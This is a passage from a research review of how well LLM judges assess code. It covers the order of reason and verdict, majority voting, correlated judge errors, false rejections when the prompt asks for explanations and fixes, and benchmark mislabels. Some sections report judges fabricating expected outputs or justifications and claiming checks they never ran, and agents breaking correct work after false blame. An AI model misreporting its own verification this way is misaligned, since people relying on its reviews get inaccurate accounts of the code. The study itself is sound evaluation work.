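Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average, without any instruction to trace the code's logic. The instruction alone made the answers about three times as long and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which is within chance. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13.2 points, 6.6 more than the sum of their separate effects (95% interval for this interaction: 3.5 to 9.6). Tracing the logic helps when it happens before the verdict. For GPT-4.1 mini, it added only 2.2 points once the reason came first, so nearly all of that model's gain came from the order.

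The likely explanation is that language models write a small piece of text at a time, with each piece depending on what is already there, and can't go back to change earlier words. The verdict can therefore depend on the written explanation only if the explanation comes first. When the verdict comes first, it depends only on what the model can work out before it starts writing, and a wrong verdict becomes part of the text that the explanation continues.

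Sometimes a model gave the wrong verdict and then reached the right one in its explanation. In one task the circuit had to output 1 exactly when its two inputs were equal, a function called XNOR. The faulty module inverted both inputs and then applied the opposite function, XOR. The inversions cancel out, so the module computed XOR. Gemma 4 answered "correct" with full confidence, worked through the possible inputs in its explanation and concluded, "The implementation is buggy." GPT-4.1 mini rejected a correct module and then wrote that its initial assessment was wrong. There were 15 such contradictions in 2,736 answers, and in all 15 cases the model reached the right verdict when it gave its reason first. These cases are too few to explain the whole gain from giving the reason first. In most wrong answers the explanation agreed with the verdict.

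Judges that already reason before answering should gain less from the new order, and most did. Five of the 12 models produce hidden reasoning first, and none of their scores changed significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote a paragraph of analysis before the requested fields anyway. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 97.4% in both orders without hidden reasoning, so a strong enough model can apparently judge these modules correctly without writing out its reasoning first.

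Researchers noticed that the order of reasons and score affects ratings before anyone tested this on circuits. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had GPT-4 rate dialogues and got an average score of 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. This shows that the order matters, but not which score is better. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), analysis before rating did better on 85% of the measures. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names. Requiring a reasoning field before the label raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77% to 98%. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 82% to 99% with that model's own reasoning mode on, so hidden reasoning doesn't always make the field redundant.

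However, the order made little difference in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which tested three small models on a fact-checking task. Accuracy changed by less than three points, and one model did slightly worse when it gave the reason before the verdict. The paper's explanation is that the task was simple enough for a model to reach a verdict immediately. This fits the result for Claude Haiku 5.5 and suggests that the order matters most when the task is hard for the judge.

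### The cost of fewer rejections

Telling judges to trace the code and give their reason before the verdict also made some of them miss more bugs. The rate of false approvals rose from 1.8% to 8.8% for GPT-4.1, from 2.6% to 14.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 26.3% to 36.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy hardly changed. Gemma 4's rate stayed at 3.5%.

When GPT-4.1 gave its reason before its verdict, it made 45 fewer false rejections and missed 8 more bugs among the 228 modules, 114 of which were faulty. Part of the change is that the model became less likely to reject any module, correct or faulty. It rejected 179 modules with the verdict first and 126 with the reason first.

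Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bug does and how common bugs are. If 5% of submissions are faulty, these rates imply that about 92% of GPT-4.1's rejections would be wrong with the verdict first and about 80% with the reason first. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and the standard prompt, about a quarter of rejections would be wrong, so choosing a better judge helps much more here than reordering GPT-4.1's answer.

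### Five votes from one model, or one vote from each of three

Another common remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority answer. Mahmud drew five answers per module from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4, raising the output randomness so that the answers could differ. In this test, the majority answer was never more accurate than a single answer, and was up to 1.3 points less accurate.

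Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.4 was wrong in about 16% of single answers and 17% of majority votes. If its five answers had gone wrong independently, the majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. Each of the three models gave five identical votes on 93% to 94% of the modules. GPT-5.4 was unanimously right on 184 modules, unanimously wrong on 28 and split on 16. Voting cannot correct the 28 unanimous errors, and the majority was right on only 6 of the 16 split modules.

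A model that has learned a false rule about bit widths will apply it each time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a related pattern outside code. In all ten comparisons, turning on a model's reasoning mode made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match, so agreement between repeated answers became weaker evidence that they were right. Voting can still help when a judge's answers vary. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared judges with human ratings and found that the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run.

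Different models are less likely to share a mistake, but combining them helped only slightly in Mahmud's study. The best trio (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b) reached 98.2%, against 97.4% for the best single model with the standard prompt, but Mahmud identified that trio from its score on the full benchmark. When Mahmud chose a trio using one part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest, it reached 97.4%, no better than one good judge.

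Disagreement between models may be more useful than their majority vote. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those verdicts matched the labels. A team could accept the shared verdicts and simulate only the nine modules on which the models disagreed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a way to calculate how little extra judges add. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

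*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The errors of code judges may be more or less correlated than this, but the small gain from the Verilog trios suggests that they are correlated too.

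### Why recall alone misleads

Recall is the share of faulty items that a judge flags, which is 100% minus its false-approval rate. GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt has higher recall on Verilog (98.2%) than Claude Haiku 5.5 (96.5%), but it rejects more than thirty times as many correct modules.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 step-by-step records, called trajectories, of a scripted agent handling customer-support requests. Of these, 100 were clean and 300 contained one planted fault each. A judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged 297 of the faulty records (99.0% recall) and all 100 clean ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 257 of the faulty records (85.7% recall) and none of the clean ones when told to check each step. Choosing by recall alone would favor the Llama judge, even though its verdicts did not help distinguish faulty records from clean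 ones.

The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, doesn't reveal the problem either. The small judge scored 0.852 out of 1, about what a judge would get by flagging every record when three-quarters are faulty. Mohammadi recommends pairing each faulty record with the clean one it came from, and subtracting the flag rate on the clean records from the rate on the faulty ones. By this measure, the small judge scores −0.01 and the larger one +0.83. On Mahmud's pairs, GPT-4.1 scores 0.39 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 0.95. The small judge's decision to flag a record gave no information about whether the record was faulty, but its answers did contain some information, since it named the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged.

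*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on a narrower task. Two models, Codestral and Qwen2.5, rewrote 51 pieces of Android code to replace outdated functions with new ones. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each rewrite used names that don't exist in Android, such as an invented constant. Half of the Codestral rewrites it flagged used only valid names. It also missed 8 rewrites from each model that did contain invented names.

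Tileria and colleagues compared an LLM judge with a conventional program that extracts each name from the code and looks it up in a table built from Android's documentation. On the Qwen2.5 rewrites, the program's recall was 73% and the judge's was 67%. They differed more in false alarms. Every rewrite the program flagged contained an invented name, while a third of the judge's flags were wrong. The comparison used a small sample and only one LLM judge. The program missed some faults partly because it can't detect when code uses a real name with the wrong kind of input.

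## Does asking for an explanation and a fix create false alarms?

Judges reject more correct programs when the prompt also asks them to explain each rejection and fix the code. Jin and Chen measured a large increase in five older models, and Farrag measured a much smaller one in six newer models. Farrag also found that most of the newer models' apparent false alarms were about programs that the benchmarks had labelled correct but that had real bugs.

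### One program, three prompts

Jin and Chen used 737 pairs of short Python programs from public benchmarks: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. Each pair has a correct program and a faulty one for the same written requirement. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

The shortest of the three prompts asks for only a verdict, the next adds an explanation, and the longest adds a fix. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected, averaged over the five models.

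| Benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 46.7% | 55.2% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

The judges also approved fewer faulty programs with the longest prompt (7.9%, against 11.5% with the shortest), but this improvement was small compared with the increase in correct programs rejected. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while its false approvals fell from four to zero.

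The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, asking for an explanation raised false rejections from 57.3% to 86.6%, and also asking for a fix lowered them slightly to 84.1%. Asking for an explanation barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate, but adding a request for a fix raised it from 23.2% to 34.1%. Asked only for an explanation, Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs but approved more than twice as many faulty ones.

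The exact rates also vary, both within and between papers. With the longest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejects 36.0% of correct HumanEval programs in the main results but 46.0% in a later table of the same paper. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier report on the same question, found that GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, compared with 26.2% in the 2026 paper. In both papers GPT-4o's rate rose steeply as the prompt got longer, so the increase is more reliable than any single figure.

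### Why a longer prompt might change the verdict

According to Jin and Chen's earlier paper, asking a judge to explain its answer and then fix the code biases it toward finding faults. The 2026 paper describes the effect as a shift in the judge's threshold, which is how strongly the code must appear faulty before the judge rejects it. A judge with a lower threshold catches more faulty programs but also rejects more correct ones.

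GPT-4o's results fit this account, but Llama's results on QuixBugs don't, because both error rates were higher with the longest prompt than with the shortest. False rejections rose from 52.5% to 77.5% and false approvals from 27.5% to 30.0%. With only 40 pairs, the small rise in false approvals may be due to chance.

All three prompts put the verdict first, so in a model that doesn't reason beforehand, the request for an explanation can affect the verdict but the explanation itself can't. The finding is therefore compatible with Mahmud's result that judges do better when they write their reasons before the verdict.

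GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its verdicts in only about 2% of its answers, and in 93% of those cases the verdict was NO but the explanation read as if the code was fine. Jin and Chen found these 61 contradictions by having GPT-4o itself compare each verdict with the explanation that followed.

The earlier paper also tried two prompts that don't ask for a fix. The first has the judge list each item in the requirement and check the code against it. The second has the judge describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. Results on MBPP were mixed, and the first prompt raised GPT-4o's rate there from 36.3% to 51.7%.

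These comparisons are with the verdict-only prompt, which doesn't ask for a fix either, so leaving out the fix can't explain the improvement. Both new prompts put the analysis before the verdict, which may have helped. But the test included only correct programs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

The original effect has other possible explanations. Jin and Chen concede that a longer prompt may suggest a stricter standard, such as following best practice. Farrag mentions that AI assistants tend to go along with the premise of a request, and a request to fix code suggests that the code needs fixing. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

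### Using the judge's own fix as a check

Jin and Chen also proposed a remedy, which they call a fix-guided verification filter. It uses the fix as evidence about whether the rejection was right. Suppose the task is to return the first even number in a list, or −1 if there is none:

```python
def first_even(nums):
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            return n
    return -1
```

A judge rejects the program, saying it "doesn't handle an empty list", and adds a line that returns −1 when the list is empty. The original already returns −1 in that case, because the loop runs zero times and the function reaches its last line. Running both versions shows that the fix doesn't change the output.

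The filter acts only when the judge answers NO and supplies a fix. It runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o writes to match the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

| Original program | Judge's fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Change the verdict to YES, since the fix was unnecessary |
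| Passes | Fails | Change the verdict to YES, since the fix broke the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the NO |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests alone and ask the judge again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests; keep the NO if that settles nothing |

The filter reduced average false rejections under the longest prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False approvals rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark.

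Part of this success comes from having good tests. A benchmark supplies them, but a team reviewing new code may have none for the behaviour the code adds. A team that has such tests can run them directly and has less need for a judge.

### The same experiment with six newer models

Farrag reused Jin and Chen's programs, prompts and filter code, and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. The new judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8.

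Farrag scored the answers with the original labels, again after an audit removed programs with doubtful labels, and again after adjudication (checking disputed programs against their written requirements).

| Labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Python only) | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points (3.4 to 7.4) |
| Audited | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points (4.0 to 6.7) |
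| Adjudicated | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points (1.1 to 3.2) |

Under the original scoring, the newer judges in Farrag's study rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older judges in Jin and Chen's. The longest prompt raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points in Farrag's study and 18.8 in Jin and Chen's, but the relative increases were close, at 1.37 times and 1.45 times the starting rate.

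On the audited programs, the false alarm rate went up for all six models when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, by between 2.6 percentage points (GPT-6 Luna) and 8.3 (Qwen 3.8 Flash). Most verdicts on correct programs were the same with either prompt. Out of 2,537 pairs of answers, 158 changed from approval to rejection and 22 changed from rejection to approval.

Before running the experiment, Farrag set five points as the smallest increase that would justify switching to a shorter prompt. The audited result is too close to that threshold to show whether the switch is justified, and the adjudicated result is clearly below it.

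### Programs that were wrongly labelled correct

The tests published with Jin and Chen's MBPP programs have this form (the values here are invented):

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3) == 9
    assert candidate(4) == 16
```

These lines define a function called `check`, but the published code never calls it, so its tests never run. Every program that loads without an error is counted as passing, including all 533 copies of the correct programs and 252 faulty ones. When Farrag added the missing call, every faulty program failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct copies.

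The wrong labels came from the benchmarks, but the missing call let them go unnoticed. It also left the filter without working tests on MBPP.

MBPP's 533 pairs also cover only 91 tasks, so each program labeled correct appears about six times. Eight of these programs fail when Farrag runs proper tests on them, and they appear in 46 pairs. A judge that spots one of these bugs can lose several points for it.

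Some programs labelled faulty appear to be wrong only in their indentation, which the prompts tell judges to ignore. Of the 528 distinct faulty MBPP programs, 277 don't compile, mostly because of bad indentation. Farrag found that 28 of these match an apparently correct program in everything except indentation. A judge that follows its instructions and approves one of the 28 is marked as having given a false approval.

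For the audit, Farrag ran each program against the strongest public tests available and removed those whose results contradicted their label, that didn't compile or that couldn't be tested. That left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled faulty. Further checks revealed defects in 79 of the 424, almost one in five.

One of the 79 is supposed to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. It returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7, so the answer should be 7. The example in the task's description is also wrong, because it gives 4 for an input of 5, and 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

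Many of the other defects are in the Java translations. A line-by-line translation of correct Python can be wrong because the two languages handle integers differently. A Python integer can be as large as memory allows, but a Java `int` wraps around to negative numbers above about 2.1 billion. The remainder can also differ when a negative number is divided. For example, `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python and −1 in Java.

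Because of these defects, the false-rejection rate includes rejections of programs that were actually defective. In 406 cases with the longest prompt, one of the six judges rejected an audited "correct" program and supplied a fix that Farrag could extract. The program was defective in 285 of those cases (70%), so the judge was right to reject it, at least if it did so for the right reason. The last systematic check of rejected programs found 39 defective ones, and a judge had named the actual defect in 29 of them.

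The longer prompt also seems to have helped judges catch these overlooked defects. By a rough calculation from Farrag's rates, the judges rejected the 79 defective programs about 40% of the time when they gave only a verdict and about 60% of the time when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the extra rejections counted as false under the audited labels were rejections of faulty programs. This benefit couldn't show up on the deliberately faulty programs, because the judges caught about 99% of them with either prompt.

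Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. Approved programs may contain undiscovered defects. If they do, the judges caught a smaller share of the hidden defects than this calculation suggests, and the adjudicated false-rejection rates are slightly too low.

For 29 of the 79 programs, the only failure occurs at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the language to store. If the requirement doesn't cover such numbers, it is debatable whether the failure is a defect, as it is for the list function that crashes on an empty list. If these 29 programs count as correct, the false-rejection rates rise from 3.7% and 5.9% to 5.0% and 8.7%.

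### What the explanation and the fix are worth

When a judge correctly rejected a faulty program, its fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. Some of those test suites were weak, and on the two strongest, for HumanEval and part of MBPP, 85.1% of fixes passed.

Two other language models compared the explanations with the planted bugs and judged that 99.5% identified the bug. Jin and Chen's figures were much lower, between 38% and 75%, but they measured whether the explanation fitted the bug's category, such as "missing logic" or "operator misuse". A judge can point to the right line and still describe the fault in a way that suggests a different category.

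Farrag tested the two grading models with 60 explanations each that had known answers, plus 60 harder ones, half of which blamed an unchanged line in the same program. The models graded all of them correctly, but no person checked the real explanations. The grading also covered only programs with a planted bug that the judge had correctly rejected, so the 99.5% doesn't apply to false rejections.

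Farrag used the adjudicated rates to project what a developer would receive per 100 submissions:

| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| **10 of 100 faulty** | | |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none requested | 9.2 |
| **30 of 100 faulty** | | |
| Correct programs rejected | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 29.7 | 29.8 |
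| Fixes that pass the tests | none requested | 27.7 |

With 10 faulty programs, the longer prompt produces two extra false alarms and about nine working fixes. With the audited labels, the number of extra false alarms would be 4.9. A developer who reads the reviews will probably find that the fixes outweigh the false alarms. An automated system that uses only the verdict gets the false alarms but doesn't use the fixes, though it might still catch a few more subtle bugs.

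A team could also ask for a verdict first and request the explanation and fix only if the judge rejects the code. This might avoid the extra false alarms, but Farrag didn't test it.

### Fixes that break working code

A false alarm does more damage if someone applies the suggested fix. Of the 406 fixes to programs that the audit had labelled correct, 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or didn't run. Of the 121 fixes to programs that still looked correct after adjudication, 35 (28.9%) did, though the 95% interval is wide (14% to 44%). The other fixes passed the tests, so they were at worst unnecessary, unless they introduced bugs that the tests missed.

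*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of applying every fix automatically. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A second model reviewed each solution without running it, then either kept it or replaced it with a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Working solutions broken | Faulty solutions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
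| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 106 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 83 | 26 of 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 of 83 | 21 of 33 |

GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the pass rate of Claude's solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%, while Claude's reviews raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%. The effect of a review depends on the quality of the original code as well as the reviewer. Because 106 of Claude's 116 solutions already worked, a reviewer could fix at most ten and could break any of the rest.

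False criticism can also mislead the model that does the repair. In *CIVER* (2026), Song, Haque and colleagues gave a coding agent 121 software issues to resolve. It resolved 61% without a review, 93% with an accurate review and 53% with a false one. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had finished a task correctly and then received a message wrongly blaming their work for a later failure, a claim they couldn't check themselves. The agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs, often after recovering the evidence that supported that work.

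### Stronger models and the results of running the code

For two of the judges, Farrag also tested a stronger model from the same family. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the rejection rate by about two percentage points for each stronger model and about eight for each weaker one.

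These rates use the audited labels, so a lower rate isn't always better. A perfect judge would reject the 79 defective programs and have a rate of 18.6%. Claude Opus rejected only about 16 of the 424 programs, so it must have approved at least 63 of the defective ones. It may have treated some defects as outside the task, but even excluding the 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits, it approved at least 34 of the other 50.

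Farrag also ran each program on the examples printed in its requirement and added the value returned, the value expected and whether they matched to the judge's longest prompt. False rejections fell by only 1.5 points on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels they fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. The effect was probably small because the judges' objections are mostly about inputs that the examples don't cover.

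Letting the judge run code didn't clearly help either. Farrag gave the longest prompt to OpenAI's Codex coding agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and could run Python. The agent rejected all 157 faulty HumanEval programs but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%), compared with an average of 8.8% for the six judges. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 runs. In 168 of those, it ran only its own fixed version of the program, so it never tested whether the original had the fault it reported. It ran the program as submitted only once. Farrag tested only one agent at one setting, and didn't test the same model without tools.

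### Why the filter did less

With the newer judges, Jin and Chen's filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections (32%) on the audited Python programs. The overall false-rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, and the false-approval rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the original study, the filter removed more than half of the false rejections on every benchmark.

The wrong labels explain much of the difference. The filter kept 82 rejections because the fix and the program labelled correct gave different outputs on some input. Farrag checked each of these inputs and found that the requirement allowed 64 of them. Of those 64, the original program was right on only two and the fix was right on 57, so the filter correctly kept those 57 rejections. Excluding the programs that Farrag showed to be defective, the filter reversed 30 of 58 false rejections (52%).

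Farrag also ran the filter once with the benchmarks' hidden tests and once with only the examples printed in the requirement, and the results were almost identical. Most of the reversals came from comparing the original program with the fixed version on newly written inputs, which requires no known right answer. But when the MBPP tests were never called, the filter turned 19 correct rejections into approvals, compared with 11 when the tests ran.

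Evidence from real projects is limited and less encouraging. Song and colleagues applied a method inspired by the filter to comments on real code changes. False comments fell from 2.14 to 1.92 per change, but the share of valid comments the method kept also fell, from 58% to 54%.

### What remains in dispute

Both studies found that judges reject more correct programs when they have to give an explanation and a fix. The studies differ on the size of the increase. The reason is unclear, because the models, sampling settings, system prompt and the way the judges received their requests all changed between the two studies, and Farrag can't separate their effects.

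Wrong labels can't account for all of the rejections. Farrag found defects in about a fifth of the audited programs, but Llama 3.1 8B rejected around four-fifths of the programs labeled correct in the original study, so many of its rejections must have been false. Nobody has rescored the older models' answers with the corrected labels, so the size of the original effect remains uncertain.

Jin and Chen treat the extra rejections under the longer prompt as a bias towards finding fault, but Farrag's adjudication suggests that, for newer models, the longer prompt also uncovers real bugs that the benchmark missed. However, Farrag adjudicated the programs after seeing the results, and 29 of the rejected programs remained ambiguous after adjudication.

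Farrag's main analysis used one answer for each combination of judge, program and prompt, which leaves some noise in the comparison. When judges happened to answer the same request twice, the verdict changed in 2.6% of cases. Rejections of correct programs were much less stable, and 28 of the 167 that had a second answer became approvals.

Both experiments used short functions that a judge can read in full. In a large project, the relevant code may be in other files, the requirement may be vague, and there may be no examples to run. A longer prompt could cause more or fewer false alarms there, and neither study shows which.

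## Why the same judges approve faulty code

The Verilog and Python judges mostly erred by rejecting correct code, but on harder problems judges can err mostly by approving faulty code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote programs for almost 1,000 programming-contest problems and weaker models judged whether each program was correct. Two of the three judges made more than three times as many false approvals as false rejections.

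### Faults that the sample inputs don't reveal

In the simplest version of the test, the judge saw only the problem and the program, and couldn't run any code. Hidden tests determined whether each program was actually correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures for how many programs were correct.

| Judge | Author of the programs | False approvals (of all verdicts) | False rejections (of all verdicts) | False-approval rate | False-rejection rate |
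|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | 17.0% | 4.7% | about 64% | about 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 13.0% | 3.7% | about 40% | about 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 11.3% | 13.8% | about 32% | about 21% |

By comparison, eleven of Mahmud's twelve judges approved at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits. The contest problems are harder, and the faulty programs are serious attempts by models stronger than the judge, so the faults are probably less obvious.

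One problem is to build a tree with *n* nodes. A node's size counts the node itself and everything below it, and the sizes must add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, because the root has size 3 and the other two nodes have size at least 1 each. The program wrongly uses *n* as its lower limit for the total. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it should report that no such tree exists, but it prints a tree whose total is 5.

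Qwen3.5-35B approved this program. It traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, none of which exposed the missing check. It found no mistakes and listed several further checks as passed. When a second model, acting as a critic, pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried the three-node case and rejected the program.

To reject a correct program, a judge has to conclude that it has a fault, but it can approve a faulty program just by not trying the input that exposes the fault. Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus to label the judges' reasoning, and the labels are consistent with this difference. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, 92% to 100% of the false approvals were labeled as shortcuts, most often because the judge repeated a claim from the discussion as if it had checked it. In most false rejections, the labels indicate that the judge reasoned its way to the wrong answer. No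 person checked these labels, and the next case gives a reason to be careful with them.

### A special case that was there, and a derivation that wasn't

The same paper describes a judge that seems to invent a safeguard. In the problem, a grid point is "special" if its distance from the origin is at most *n*. The task is to find the smallest number of points to block so that no path of single steps leads from a special point to one that isn't special. The core of the program, by gpt-oss-120b, is:

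```python
if n == 0:
    print(1)
    return
m = 1
while m < n:
    m <<= 1      # double m
print(4 * m)
```

The program is faulty, but gpt-oss-20b approved it with a confidence of 0.99.

The judge wrote that the program prints 1 when `n==0`, but according to the paper, the program has no such special case. Without one, the loop would never run for *n* = 0, `m` would stay at 1 and the program would print 4 instead of the correct answer, 1.

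However, the full transcript at the end of the paper includes the program's first three lines, which the discussion leaves out. For *n* = 0, the program prints 1 and stops. The judge was right about that, so the discussion is wrong to treat it as an invention.

The actual fault is in the formula. For *n* = 4 the program prints 16, but a count by hand gives 20. Twenty special points have a neighbour that isn't special: (4, 0) is next to (5, 0), for example, and (3, 1) is next to (4, 1). These points and their neighbours form 20 separate pairs. Each pair must contain at least one blocked point, so at least 20 points must be blocked, and blocking the 20 special points is enough.

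The judge invented an expected output rather than a line of code. The problem gives answers for 1, 2 and 3, and the program gets all three right. The judge also tested 10, for which the program prints 64, and entered 64 as the expected output. The right answer is 56. Since the problem gives no answer for 10, the judge had probably used the formula it was meant to be checking. It also wrote that the formula came from a geometric analysis in the problem statement, but the statement contains no such analysis, which came from the model defending the program.

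The critic in this debate correctly judged the program to be wrong but gave a false reason. It claimed that the program prints `4 * n`, which would give 12 for *n* = 3 instead of 16. The judge found that the code prints `4 * m` and rejected both the complaint and the correct verdict. A non-existent error can therefore contribute to a false approval by discrediting a reviewer whose verdict is correct.

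In another case, Qwen3.5-35B reportedly missed a safeguard and rejected a correct program. It objected that when `prev_node` is −1, the program overwrites the last item of a list, because Python treats position −1 as the last one. Python does work that way, but the line above allows the write only if `prev_node != -1`. (The paper quotes this line without printing the full transcript.)

Judges report non-existent errors and approve faulty code because they misdescribe the code. A judge reports a bug when it leaves out a check that is present, and misses a real bug when it makes up a justification that the code doesn't contain.

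### Faults outside the judge's view

Some faults aren't in the text that the judge receives. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, tested models on merge conflicts, which arise routinely in shared projects when two programmers change the same lines in different ways and someone has to combine the changes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 132 resolutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each acceptably matched the developer's own.

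A conventional program also checked each complete file for leftover conflict markers, Java syntax errors and duplicate declarations. Five resolutions failed this check, three for syntax errors and two for duplicate declarations. The judge had accepted four of the five.

Shen concludes that checks of code structure shouldn't be left to an LLM. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it was uneven. The judge saw the conflicting lines and the two resolutions, while the conventional check read the whole file. If a model's resolution repeats a method that already follows the conflict, the file contains the method twice, but the judge sees only one copy. In addition, the judge's task was to compare meanings, not to check whether the file compiles.

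The same judge erred toward rejection instead when Shen compared it with human ratings of 292 resolutions by older merge tools. It accepted none of the 111 that people had rejected, but it rejected 64 of the 181 that people had accepted (35%). Shen concludes that the judge's approvals can be trusted. However, even for similar cases, zero out of 111 is consistent with an actual rate of false approvals of up to about 3%, and the four broken files show that the result doesn't extend to every kind of fault.

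### Wrong rules that leave the numbers right

A fault is also easy to miss when it doesn't change the result. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) studied worked solutions to engineering problems. Most of these solutions aren't code, but they proceed in steps as a program does. The researchers took 60 sound solutions and misstated one rule, criterion or formula in each without changing any numbers. An altered step might describe a flow as smooth above a certain limit instead of below it, with the numbers still correct.

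Four LLM judges each saw the altered and original versions of every step separately. The best judge labeled about a third of the altered steps as errors. Judges could also label a step "Other", which covered nonsense and formatting problems. Counting that label as a detection raises the best result to 33 of 60. None of the judges raised a false alarm on the original steps.

In an earlier version of the evaluator, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also each accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps they judged, excluding solutions by one weak model. These percentages may not apply to ordinary review, because the judges saw only steps that an automatic comparison had failed to match with the reference solution.

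Judges sometimes credited a solution with content that experts couldn't confirm. One judge decided whether a solution had reached a particular intermediate value. Two experts read each of 49 cases in which it had answered yes, and 15 of their 98 readings didn't support that answer.

The benchmark also includes a small test on code. Its problems come from 150 Python programs, each of which generates a question and a full solution. Three LLM judges reviewed the programs and some of their output. Gull and colleagues checked 45 claims in the judges' explanations and found 11 unfounded. After they repaired the programs the judges had flagged, the judges passed 147 of the 150. Human experts then rejected 15 of those 147 by majority vote. So the same judges made unfounded claims about some programs and missed problems in others. Some of the 15 may not have had coding bugs, because the experts also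 considered whether each problem was physically plausible and clearly worded.

### Approvals that the tests got wrong

False approvals can come from bad labels, as false rejections did in Farrag's study. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tested a judge on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The judge approved 30% of the programs that failed their tests when it saw only the program, and 90% when it read a debate about the program. They attributed the difference to tests that didn't match the written tasks.

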